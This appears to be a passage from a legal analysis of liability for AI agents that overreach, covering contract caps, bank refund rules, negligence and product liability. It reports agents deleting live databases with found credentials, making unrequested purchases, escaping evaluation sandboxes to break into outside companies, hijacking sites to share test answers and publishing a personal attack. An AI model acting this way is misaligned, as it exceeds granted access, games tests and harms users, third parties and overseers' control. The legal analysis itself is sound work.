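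### When do courts refuse to enforce a cap?

Courts are much more likely to enforce a liability cap for an ordinary mistake than for serious misconduct. OpenAI's terms are governed by California law, and section 1668 of the state's Civil Code forbids contracts that excuse a party from its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this ban applies to caps as well as to complete exclusions. The court left companies free to limit damages for a simple breach of contract.

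The same court held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that an agreement generally cannot release a party in advance from liability for gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from ordinary care. That case concerned a child's death at a summer camp, and a developer would argue that the rule should not extend to a liability cap agreed between two businesses. A firm would have a fair chance of defeating the cap if the developer knew from repeated reports that its agent deleted live databases but kept selling it without a confirmation step, though a single unexpected deletion would not be enough.

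Unconscionability is the other main ground. Courts look at how the parties reached the agreement and how one-sided its terms are. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a disclaimer putting all responsibility on users may be vulnerable. Consumers have a stronger argument than businesses because they cannot negotiate and a $100 limit may bear no relation to the harm. Judges usually expect businesses to protect their own interests. A low price is also a reasonable argument for a low cap, since a $200 monthly subscription could not pay for insurance against damage to every database customers might connect.

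European law gives users more protection. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a trader from excluding liability to consumers for carelessly performed services. It also gives consumers a remedy if digital content damages their other digital content because the trader failed to take reasonable care, which could cover a deleted inbox. Where the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 applies, a business that signs another's standard terms can challenge a liability cap in court as unreasonable. EU law makes unfair terms in consumer contracts unenforceable.

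### The client's contract with the firm

The client and its customers never agreed to the developer's terms, so none of those terms bind them. Contract law gives the client no basis for a claim against the developer, but the client can sue for the full $60,000 if it can find another legal basis.

Contract may be the client's simplest claim against the firm. If the firm promised to keep the data safe and available, it broke that promise when the data disappeared, and the client doesn't have to prove carelessness or work out whose act the deletion was. If the firm promised only to take reasonable care, the client must prove carelessness. The firm's standard terms may cap its liability.

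The danger for a company in the middle, as PocketOS was, is a mismatch between its client and supplier contracts. If it owes its clients $60,000 and can recover only $2,400 from its supplier, it has to absorb or insure the difference.

### The terms of the website the agent visits

The Ninth Circuit vacated Amazon's injunction against Perplexity but left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service against its users. Under those terms, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use* in September 2026, customers accept responsibility for everything that happens under their account or password. The terms also bar any agent that does not identify itself at all times. Every request an agent makes must include the word "Agent" and the agent's name, and the agent must stay away if Amazon asks it to.

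The account clause could settle many disputes about unwanted purchases without any need to apply the law of authority. A customer who has agreed to be responsible for all activity on an account will struggle to disown an order that an agent placed through it. If the cloud provider's terms contain such a clause, the firm is even less likely to escape the $18,000 plan.

The identification rule could help customers, though, because a shop that knows it is dealing with an agent has more reason to ask whether the customer really wants 1,000 of something.

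A user whose agent breaks these terms may be in breach without knowing it, because breach of contract requires no intent. The user may not even have seen the terms, since the UETA lets an agent accept terms that no individual has reviewed. A website could therefore sue a user whose agent broke into its systems without the user's knowledge, but it would have to show that the user was bound by the terms and that the terms covered what the agent did.

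For ordinary shopping, damages would be close to nothing, since the shop has made a sale. The shop is more likely to close the account. Commenting on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman worries that more contractual barriers could expose people to serious liability unless they check that they have permission before visiting each site. He also sees the case for enforcing a preference Amazon had stated so clearly.

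Retailers are likely to write more terms of this kind. In *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) advise them to prohibit automated agents explicitly and to keep records of any warnings they send. Those records could also support a claim against the developer, because a company that knows about a contract and deliberately causes a customer to break it can be liable for interfering with it. Amazon, for example, had told Perplexity about its rules before the launch.

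### Does the bank have to refund the money?

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, protects American consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts, including debit card payments. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, and a consumer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for later reports, and there is no limit if the consumer waits more than 60 days.

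A transfer is unauthorised if "a person other than the consumer" starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) notes that this excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", such as a card or login details. If a man lends his nephew a debit card to buy milk and the nephew buys a television, the bank does not have to refund him. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* applies the same reasoning to an AI agent that goes beyond what the consumer intended.

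The rule refers to a "person", and an AI agent is not one, but that probably does not help the consumer. If the agent is a tool, the consumer made the transfer, so it was not unauthorised. If the relevant person is the company running the agent, the consumer gave that company the login details, so the exclusion applies.

The consumer has a better argument if the agent used details that nobody gave it. PocketOS's agent found a credential in an unrelated file, and a shopping agent might find a bank password in an old email. The consumer could argue that they never furnished the access device to anyone. The bank could still reply that the consumer's own tool made the payment, and Regulation E does not clearly resolve that dispute.

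A consumer who wants to stop an agent should tell the bank at once, because the exclusion ends when the bank learns that the other person no longer has permission. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) notes that Regulation E also covers an "incorrect" transfer. This provision is unlikely to help if the bank sent exactly the amount the agent ordered. Regulation E protects only consumers, so it does not cover the firm with the $18,000 plan.

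Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. A payment counts as authorised if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority, so the bank again has a strong argument that the payment was authorised. But Mondaq notes that cardholders can separately dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. If Fowler had refused the eggs at the door, this might have been his best route to a refund.

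The big card networks promise more than the law requires, that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, but this protection depends on what "unauthorised" means. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may send payments through newer systems, such as those using cryptocurrency, that have no comparable protection.

### What regulators and card networks have said

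American regulators have said little about this. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association found no specific federal guidance on payments by AI agents and expected no immediate change, although it suggested the industry could write its own private rules. As of November, Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes, had found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulations E and Z.

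The card networks have concentrated on making agent payments work. Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that Visa, which processed more than 106 million disputes in 2025, has launched AI tools for resolving them and is extending its Trusted Agent Protocol to bill payments. Mastercard has carried out its first agent payment in Hong Kong. None of this establishes who pays when a genuine agent uses a genuine card to buy something its user did not want.

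The Uniform Law Commission's *Study Committees* page lists a joint project with the American Law Institute on payment fraud, which could lead to changes in state laws on cheques and bank transfers. But an overhelpful agent commits no fraud, so new fraud rules might not cover it.

The UK has moved a little further. Its Financial Conduct Authority said on 31 March 2026 that it was considering whether agent payments need new regulation, and Chargeflow also lists a Treasury consultation on them. Existing UK law already differs, because it treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. Sharing login details therefore doesn't authorise every payment, though a customer who was grossly negligent with those details can still bear the loss. It is still undecided whether telling an agent to "find the cheapest eggs" is consent to buy them.

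## When is someone negligent for what an agent did?

A person or company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care, and so causes damage of a kind the law compensates. The plaintiff must prove each of these. As in contract, a defendant can be liable even if nobody intended the agent's act or knew about it. Negligence law matters most to people whom no contract protects, such as the client in the cloud-bill example, which has no agreement with the agent's developer. In the 2026 incidents, carelessness is often fairly easy to find. Plaintiffs are more likely to have trouble showing that the law compensates their damage, because much of it is lost data and money, not injuries or broken objects.

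### Who owes a duty of care to a stranger?

In American law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally owes reasonable care to the people it endangers, including strangers. OpenAI ran its own agents in the ExploitGym tests, so it can hardly argue that somebody else created the risk. Ahmed Ghappour, the lawyer who told TechCrunch that an AI agent is not like an employee, also said that "the model is the company's tool". In his view, a company that deploys something able to break into systems cannot then disown where it goes, as quoted by Scott, in *Your Agent Hacked a Company. Now Who Pays?*

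A developer that only sells an agent is further from the harm, but an injured person no longer needs a contract with the developer to sue it for negligence. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue a carmaker over a collapsed wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Courts later extended the same protection to bystanders. According to Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), software developers typically have a duty to make their software reliable and a duty to give adequate instructions for using it.

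Herbosch finds that a deployer's duty depends on its relationship with the victim, so no single duty covers every deployer. A doctor who uses an AI tool, for example, owes patients the same care as any other doctor. The firm in the cloud-bill example had a close relationship with its client because it was looking after the client's data, but it had no such relationship with the client's customers.

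A pending case may show how far a developer's duty to strangers extends. The family of Tiru Chabba, whom a gunman killed at Florida State University in April 2025, is suing OpenAI for compensatory and punitive damages, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. That claim concerns a chatbot. A stranger harmed by an overhelpful agent has an easier argument on duty, because the harm didn't result from a third party's crime, as Chabba's death did.

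### How much care is enough?

The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been on board was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability of a breakaway (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). Under the Hand formula, a defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if

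B < P × L.

Suppose one deletion request in 50,000 wrongly destroys $100,000 of data, the combined loss of the firm and its client in the cloud-bill example. The expected loss is $100,000 ÷ 50,000, or $2 a request. A confirmation step costs 50 cents, or about 30 seconds of an employee's time at $60 an hour. No precaution works every time, so the firm should compare that cost only with the loss the step would prevent. It should adopt the step if doing so prevents more than a quarter of such losses, because a quarter of $2 is 50 cents.

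Negligence law requires the firm to include other people's losses in the calculation, such as the client's $60,000. If the firm considered only its own $40,000, the expected loss would be 80 cents a request, and the confirmation step would seem worthwhile only if it prevented more than 62.5% of losses.

A precaution's design matters as much as its price. Herbosch describes "alert fatigue", in which people who must override many warnings stop paying attention to them. The invented figures below show how alert fatigue can change the result.

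| Precaution | Cost per request | Losses prevented | Expected saving per request | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every deletion, and the employee reads each request | $0.50 | 60% | $1.20 | Yes |
| Confirm every deletion, but the employee clicks through most of them | $0.50 | 20% | $0.40 | No |
| Confirm only large deletions, one request in ten | $0.05 | 50% | $1.00 | Yes |
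| Let customers undo any deletion for 48 hours | $0.10 | 90% | $1.80 | Yes |

One precaution can also change whether another is worthwhile. With a working 48-hour undo, only 20 cents of expected loss remains per request, so confirming every deletion at 50 cents is no longer worthwhile, though confirming only large deletions still is. Railway introduced this kind of undo after the PocketOS deletion. Before then, Cursor and PocketOS had more reason to ask for confirmation, because a mistake was harder to reverse.

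Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. A judge normally asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and often nobody knew the probability of harm beforehand. Real figures are rare, but Anthropic's records show three incidents in 141,006 test runs. If each intrusion cost its victims $1 million (an invented sum), the expected loss was about $21 a run, or $3 million in total. Anthropic discovered the rate only afterwards, but even a much lower estimate of the risk would have justified checking whether a supposedly sealed environment could reach the internet, because the check takes little effort and covers every run in that environment. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) attributes the incidents to human error.

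A developer does not have to build a perfect agent. Herbosch points out that further training eventually costs more than the errors it prevents, and that an agent can make mistakes without its developer having been careless. A court should look at how well the agent does its intended job, whether the developer warned deployers about likely errors, and whether people can supervise it. Deployers must choose an agent that suits the task and supervise it sensibly. The firm's clearest mistake was leaving an administrator's credential in an old file. It could have removed the credential in minutes, and had reason to do so whether or not it used AI.

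It is harder to call an individual user careless. In a case Axios reported, an Australian man's agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system after he asked it only for a place in a full fitness class. That is an ordinary request, and making it wasn't careless unless he knew that his agent tended to break into systems. Herbosch would expect more care from people who know more about an agent's limits. That seems right, and it gives developers a reason to explain those limits clearly.

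### Would more care have prevented the loss?

The client must also prove that the loss would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken care, so a firm that was careless under the Hand formula may still pay nothing. Suppose the confirmation step would prevent 40% of wrongful deletions. The formula requires the step, because it costs 50 cents and saves 80. But if the firm skips it and the client has only statistics, the client cannot show that confirmation would probably have stopped this particular deletion, since there is a 60% chance that it would not have. The same problem affects any 50-cent precaution that prevents more than 25% but no more than 50% of these losses.

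Evidence about the particular case can supply the missing proof. For instance, the employee who would have received the request might testify that she knew the folder held the client's records. The client can also argue more simply that the agent could not have deleted anything without the credential. If that is true, the client need not speculate about what an employee would have clicked.

Herbosch notes that patients face a similar problem when a doctor's carelessness only reduces their chance of recovery. Some states compensate them for the lost chance. By analogy, the client would get 40% of $60,000, or $24,000. But courts have mostly confined this rule to medical malpractice, and Herbosch expects other victims of AI to struggle with causation. Another solution is to make the defendant disprove causation. The European Commission proposed such a rule in 2022 but later withdrew it.

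### Does an unexpected method break the chain?

The law limits liability to harm of a foreseeable kind, but the defendant usually need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In *United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949), a young man was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a small room where a gas heater had an open flame. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, and the machine exploded, killing him. Mississippi's highest court upheld the verdict against his employer. Nobody could have predicted what the rat would do, but an explosion was a foreseeable result of using gasoline near a flame.

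Herbosch applies the same principle to AI agents. A firm that gives an agent wide access to its storage can foresee that the agent might delete the wrong files, even if it cannot foresee which credential the agent will use. Likewise, a company isolates a hacking test because the model might otherwise attack real systems, so that kind of harm is foreseeable even if the model escapes through a flaw that nobody had discovered. A man who asks an agent for a place in a fitness class has a better argument that a break-in was a different kind of harm from anything he risked.

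Whether someone is negligent depends partly on how broadly a court describes the harm. If the harm is described as "an AI agent may do something wrong", almost anything is foreseeable. Yao accepts that a broad description can establish that some duty exists, but argues that it doesn't show how to divide the blame between a user and a developer when neither foresaw the agent's steps. In 2025, Herbosch started from the premise that AI systems did specific tasks and so made identifiable kinds of mistakes, but conceded that greater autonomy might change the analysis. That premise is already harder to apply to a coding agent that can run any command.

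A developer may also argue that the deployer's carelessness was the real cause. Tesla made a similar argument after an accident involving a semi-autonomous car. Herbosch doubts that it will often succeed for AI, because American law can hold a party liable when its carelessness enables someone else's. If a developer can foresee that busy customers will leave powerful credentials in old files, a customer's doing so does not excuse the developer for building an agent with no limit on using them.

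### What did the 2026 disclosures change?

Courts judge foreseeability by what the defendant knew or should have known when it acted, so the date of the act matters. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, described the Hugging Face break-in as the first cyber attack "conceived, designed, and executed by AI". A smaller developer that had run a similar test in June could use her description to argue that nobody expected such an attack at the time.

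That argument is weaker for OpenAI because of its internal warnings in May and June. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that outside researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. If OpenAI knew this at the time, an attack on a third party in July was easy to foresee.

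Since 21 July, any company running hacking tests has been on notice that models can escape them, and since 30 July, that an outside partner may leave the internet connected. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the partner involved in Anthropic's incidents, for giving a Meta model internet access. A defendant that repeats a published mistake will have the weakest case. Legal experts in a Reuters question-and-answer article carried by the Independent Tribune expect foreseeability to become easier to argue if such breaches grow more common.

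The disclosures are less informative about ordinary use. Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel* points out that the incidents OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that summer all came from evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions. A firm that uses a commercial agent to cut its cloud bill could fairly call those incidents irrelevant, but not the one at PocketOS, where a commercial coding agent deleted live data during routine work in April. A developer also could not claim to be surprised that models take shortcuts. Scott recalls that in 2016 an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race, because that scored more points.

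What a company should have known depends partly on what its competitors publish. MIT Technology Review reports that transparency laws in three states, including California and New York, require a developer to report an incident only if it is very serious, for example if it kills or injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. Smaller incidents can therefore stay private, so other developers may not have heard of them, but the developer that had the incident can't use that excuse. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect AI lawsuits to draw on "a historic paper trail". Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief quoted by Tucker, expects accountability to depend on what companies knew, how well they understood the risks and what guardrails they had.

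### Is lost data the kind of damage that counts?

The economic loss rule is the main obstacle to negligence claims over AI agents. Under this rule, negligence law usually compensates financial loss only if it follows from an injury to the plaintiff or damage to the plaintiff's property. In the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1972), workers digging up a road cut a power cable and stopped a nearby steel factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but nothing for four other batches it could not make while the power was off.

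American courts draw a similar line. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses that lost customers when a months-long gas leak drove residents away. The court saw no sensible place to cut off liability, since one careless act can cost a huge number of people money. Failures in widely used software raise the same concern because one outage can interrupt thousands of companies.

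Another version of the rule applies between parties to a contract. If the only loss is that a product or service failed to do what the contract promised, courts tend to limit the plaintiff to a contract claim. The firm's negligence claim against the developer for its own $40,000 could fail for this reason, leaving the firm with a contract claim subject to the contract's cap. The client's negligence claim against the firm could face the same objection, so a contract claim may be safer.

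There are exceptions where the defendant owed a duty that did not come from the contract. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after a faulty CrowdStrike security update disabled computers worldwide in July 2024. CrowdStrike argued that Delta was presenting a contract dispute as a tort. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta's gross negligence claim go ahead, noting that Delta had alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. Checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet is a similarly easy precaution.

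The client's $60,000 claim against the developer depends mainly on whether deleted data is damaged property. Courts interpreting insurance policies have disagreed about this. A federal judge in Arizona held in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000) that "physical damage" to computers included loss of access, use and functionality. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. Neither case was about negligence, but the same argument arises in negligence claims. If a court treats the data as property, the client can claim its value and the losses that follow from its destruction. Otherwise, the developer may owe nothing for its carelessness.

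Losses from downtime are harder to recover. For a day, the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS could not find their bookings. If the deleted database belonged to PocketOS, any business they lost is like the profit the factory lost on the four batches of steel it never made. Their better argument is that the booking records belonged to them.

### Who chose the end, and who chose the means?

Yao proposes a way to decide whose carelessness matters when an agent has worked through many steps. A court would examine the log, the timestamped record of instructions, approvals and actions, and classify the particular step that caused the harm. Yao's sorting rule uses four questions:

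- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor if the user chose the goal and the agent chose an unauthorised way to reach it. Someone who hires a contractor and leaves the methods to them is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. If the agent replaced the user's goal with a different one, this is autonomous drift, and Yao would hold the developer strictly liable. Most cases of overhelpful agents fit the contractor comparison, including the PocketOS deletion, because the agent there deleted the volume to fix the problem it was working on.

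Sebastian Heyneman wanted to get into Davos, and his agent chose the sponsorship as the way to do it. A general request to arrange meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment, so Yao would ask whether the software gave Heyneman a real chance to check the commitment first. If the software had no spending cap or confirmation step, the developer or deployer might be liable. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given it blanket authority to make contracts. He would still have to overcome the economic loss rule, because he lost only money.

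One incident can involve both patterns. Yao describes a coding agent whose operator told it to find bugs, respond to other programmers and write blog posts. After a software maintainer rejected its code, it reportedly published a personal attack on him. The operator had set the general goal, but nobody asked for the attack or reviewed it before publication.

The contractor comparison is imperfect because a neighbour hit by a careless roofer's tile can sue the roofer, but someone harmed by an AI agent cannot sue the agent. If the user is excused, victims can recover damages only if someone else is liable. Yao would look to the developer or deployer, comparing it to someone who "equipped the contractor with dangerous tools". In the cloud-bill example, the firm is both user and deployer, so it would lose much of the protection it gained as a user.

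Yao's reliance on logs is practical, but the likely defendants usually control them. Yao would let courts hold missing or selective logs against the company that should have kept them. Even complete logs show what an agent did more reliably than why it did it.

Herbosch starts earlier, with the decision to rely on the agent. The firm's liability then depends on whether it chose a suitable agent, understood the risks and supervised it, and the agent's choice of means matters less. A user who ignored a clear warning would fare worse under Herbosch's approach than under Yao's. Herbosch's ideal rule would go further and make developers strictly liable for most harm, except where a deployer made an informed choice to accept the risk. Herbosch's account of negligence is probably the safer guide to what courts will do now, because it needs no new categories. Yao's questions are more useful for finding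 the moment when somebody should have intervened.

### Is giving an agent a credential negligent entrustment?

Negligent entrustment is carelessly giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. The standard example is lending a car to someone who is obviously drunk. The lender is liable for their own decision to lend the car.

The idea fits a deployer that gives an administrator's credential to an agent with a record of deleting things. The formal doctrine fits less well because it covers handing a physical object to a person, and here the deployer gives a credential to software. The doctrine could apply more naturally to a developer that supplies a powerful agent to a customer it knows to be reckless, although a court would still have to treat the software as an object. Plaintiffs lose little if the doctrine does not apply, since they can describe the same decision as ordinary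 negligence.

In the cloud-bill example, the agent found the credential without the firm giving it access, so the firm's conduct is closer to leaving the keys in a parked car. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court held that a car owner who left the keys in the car was not liable to a motorcyclist whom the thief hit. The client would answer that the agent, unlike a thief acting for himself, was the firm's own tool and was working on the firm's task.

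### How do several careless parties share the loss?

Most states use comparative fault, under which the jury gives each careless party a percentage of the blame and reduces the plaintiff's damages by the plaintiff's own share. Suppose the client proves its $60,000 loss and the economic loss rule does not apply. The jury puts 50% of the blame on the firm for the credential, 30% on the developer for omitting a confirmation step, and 20% on the client for keeping no backup. The client recovers $48,000, of which $30,000 is the firm's share and $18,000 the developer's.

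In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic damages, so the client could collect the whole $48,000 from either the firm or the developer, which protects the client if the firm is insolvent. A developer that paid everything could then seek the firm's $30,000 share from the firm, and might use the indemnity in its terms to seek more. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, still follow contributory negligence, under which the client's 20% share of the fault could defeat its claim entirely.

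A legal dispute over an incident like PocketOS could involve the developer of the model, the maker of the coding tool, the hosting company and the customer that created the token. The experts in the Reuters article compare such disputes to a case in which a homeowner sues a shop over a faulty product and the shop then sues the manufacturer. They add that customers can also sue the company whose systems an agent entered if they think its security was poor. Hugging Face's customers could make that argument about the five datasets, though they would have to show that the access harmed them.

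### What would a claim by Hugging Face look like?

Ghappour called filing a negligence suit over the break-ins a "no brainer", but The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* treats it as unsettled whether a court would find an autonomous agent a foreseeable risk. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

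Ghappour's confidence seems justified on breach. You Yunting, a Chinese lawyer who summarised the TechCrunch article for the website Huxiu, reports that victims could accuse the labs of weak protection, poor monitoring and failure to restrict the models' targets. Both labs had also relaxed safeguards for the tests, which strengthens the accusation. You Yunting adds that OpenAI had set its agents some impossible tasks, such as searching a protein database that engineers had forgotten to upload. Checking that a task is possible is an easy precaution, and an agent with an impossible task has a reason to look for another route.

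OpenAI would probably argue that it took reasonable measures and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. According to Scott, security researchers told Wired that basic isolation would have prevented the break-in. A court would need expert evidence to choose between those accounts. The early warnings would weaken OpenAI's defense either way, because pausing the tests in late June would have prevented the July attack.

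Damage would be the most contested part. Nobody broke Hugging Face's machines, so OpenAI could describe the cost of rebuilding them as a purely financial loss. Hugging Face would reply that the agents had run unauthorised code on 41 of its servers, so it could not safely use them until it had restored them. That argument is stronger than the one available to a business that has only lost customers, and it resembles the Arizona court's view that lost functionality is physical damage. OpenAI will have to answer it only if Delangue changes his mind and sues.

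## Is an agent that overreaches a defective product?

To win in negligence, the client in the cloud-bill example has to show that the developer was careless. Product liability law could make that unnecessary. A company that sells a defective product can be liable for the injuries and property damage the defect causes, even to strangers and even if the company was careful. But the client would have to persuade the judge that an AI agent is a product, and prove that the agent that wiped its files while trimming a cloud bill had a kind of defect the law recognises.

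### Which kind of defect would it be?

The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability distinguishes three kinds of defect:

- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands.
- A **design defect** affects every unit, such as a saw sold without a blade guard.
- A **warning defect** is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

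A manufacturing defect is the most attractive claim for a plaintiff because the company is liable even if it was careful. Claims about design defects and inadequate warnings depend on what was reasonable, so in practice they are close to negligence claims.

A court would probably treat overreach as a design defect, though a plaintiff could try to call it a manufacturing defect. OpenAI's Operator, for instance, should have asked Geoffrey Fowler before it bought him eggs, but nothing was wrong with his copy of the software. Every customer had the same model, and variable behaviour is part of how such models work. The manufacturing label would fit better if a corrupted update had reached only some customers.

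A failure-to-warn claim is possible but narrow. Developers' terms already tell users that an agent may not act as they intended, though that is much vaguer than telling them it may use any administrator's credential it finds. The plaintiff must also show that a better warning would have made a difference, for example by leading the firm to remove the credential from its old file. The client never saw any warning. Under the Restatement, a warning doesn't excuse a company from adopting a reasonable, safer design.

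### Two tests for a bad design

Under the **consumer expectations test**, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, argue against the company that ChatGPT's design fails this test.

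In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about how a car's frame behaved in a crash, the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where jurors know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. Jurors need no expert to know that an agent tidying an inbox shouldn't empty it, but they would know much less about how a coding agent should handle a mismatched credential in a staging environment. Each well-publicised deletion may also lower what consumers expect of agents, which would weaken later claims under the test.

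The **alternative design test** requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. Courts weigh costs and risks here much as they do under the Hand formula. California makes it easier for plaintiffs because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

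### Is a missing confirmation step a design defect?

An agent that overreaches could well be a defective product, at least when it makes irreversible deletions without asking for confirmation. A confirmation step is feasible, since ordinary software has asked people to confirm deletions for decades. The plaintiff would still have to show that the step would have prevented the loss without making the agent much less useful. The developer would reply that frequent interruptions make the agent less useful and lead to alert fatigue.

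A developer that offers confirmation as an optional setting has a further defence. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing school bus hit a driver in a bus company's yard. The company had declined to buy an optional reversing alarm, and New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for leaving it off. The court limited this defence to cases where the buyer knows the product and knows that the safety feature is available, the product is reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses, and the buyer is in a position to weigh the risks.

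A software company that turns confirmations off so its agent can work overnight in a sealed test environment meets those conditions fairly well, but a small firm that never learned the setting existed does not. The injured driver lost despite not having chosen to go without the alarm, and the cloud provider's other customers or the firm's client could be in the same position.

Some alternative designs are harder to specify than a confirmation step. If PocketOS argued that Cursor's agent should never have used a token it found in an unrelated file, its expert would have to explain how the software should tell permitted credentials from forbidden ones, because coding agents often have good reason to read credentials from files. A proposal to train the model to behave better would be too vague to test.

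### What if the agent behaves differently every time?

An agent can take different steps each time it receives the same instruction, partly because the software chooses randomly among possible outputs. A developer could therefore run the client's task 1,000 times in front of an expert without a wrongful deletion.

That demonstration would prove very little. If the agent wrongly deletes data in one run out of 50,000, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is

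(1 − 1/50,000)^1,000 ≈ 98%.

It would take about 150,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

The plaintiff's expert would do better to restart the agent just before the deletion, with the same files and the same obstacle, as Anthropic did when it replayed the Mythos 5 run. Suppose the agent deletes the data in 30 of 200 replays (15%), but in only 6 of 200 (3%) once the expert adds a confirmation step. That 80% reduction is good evidence that the step would probably have prevented the original loss. The 15% rate also shows that the risk was much higher in this situation than the average over all tasks suggested.

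Such a test requires the log, the settings and the exact version of the model. Developers retire models, sometimes within months, so a plaintiff should ask early for a court order to preserve the version involved.

If the model is no longer available, the plaintiff may be able to rely on the malfunction doctrine. It lets a court infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from a defect and this one was not solely the result of other causes. The doctrine fits the cloud-bill deletion less well than it fits a new car whose steering suddenly locks, because the developer can point to a vague instruction and a stray administrator credential as other possible causes.

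### Is software a product?

American courts developed product liability for physical goods. The 1965 Restatement lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples, and the 1998 one covers tangible property and other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Courts have generally refused to include ideas and information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents weren't a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as tools. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

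The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal district court in Florida. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, and shot himself moments after one playing a *Game of Thrones* character asked him to "come home". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service rather than a product, which would have defeated her product liability claims.

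Judge Anne Conway disagreed on 21 May 2025. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia objected to what the chatbots said, but she also complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida court let a man hit by a Lyft driver claim that the app had distracted the driver.

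McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe this ruling as a departure from the prevailing theory that software isn't a product. The ruling was preliminary, so Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. No appeals court reviewed it, because the parties settled in January 2026. Eric Goldman doubted from the start that it would last, writing in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs "false hope".

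### From chatbots to agents

Conway's distinction between an app and its ideas should help the victims of AI agents. Unlike most harm from chatbots, the damage from a deletion command doesn't depend on anyone reading the words and being persuaded by them. A command is therefore closer to an aeronautical chart than to a book about mushrooms, although a developer could argue that the model only produced text and that the cloud provider's server carried it out.

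For the same reason, free speech is a weaker defence. An order to erase a storage volume is hard to describe as an idea, and Conway wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that even a chatbot's conversation was protected speech. In litigation over the 2025 Florida State University shooting, a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

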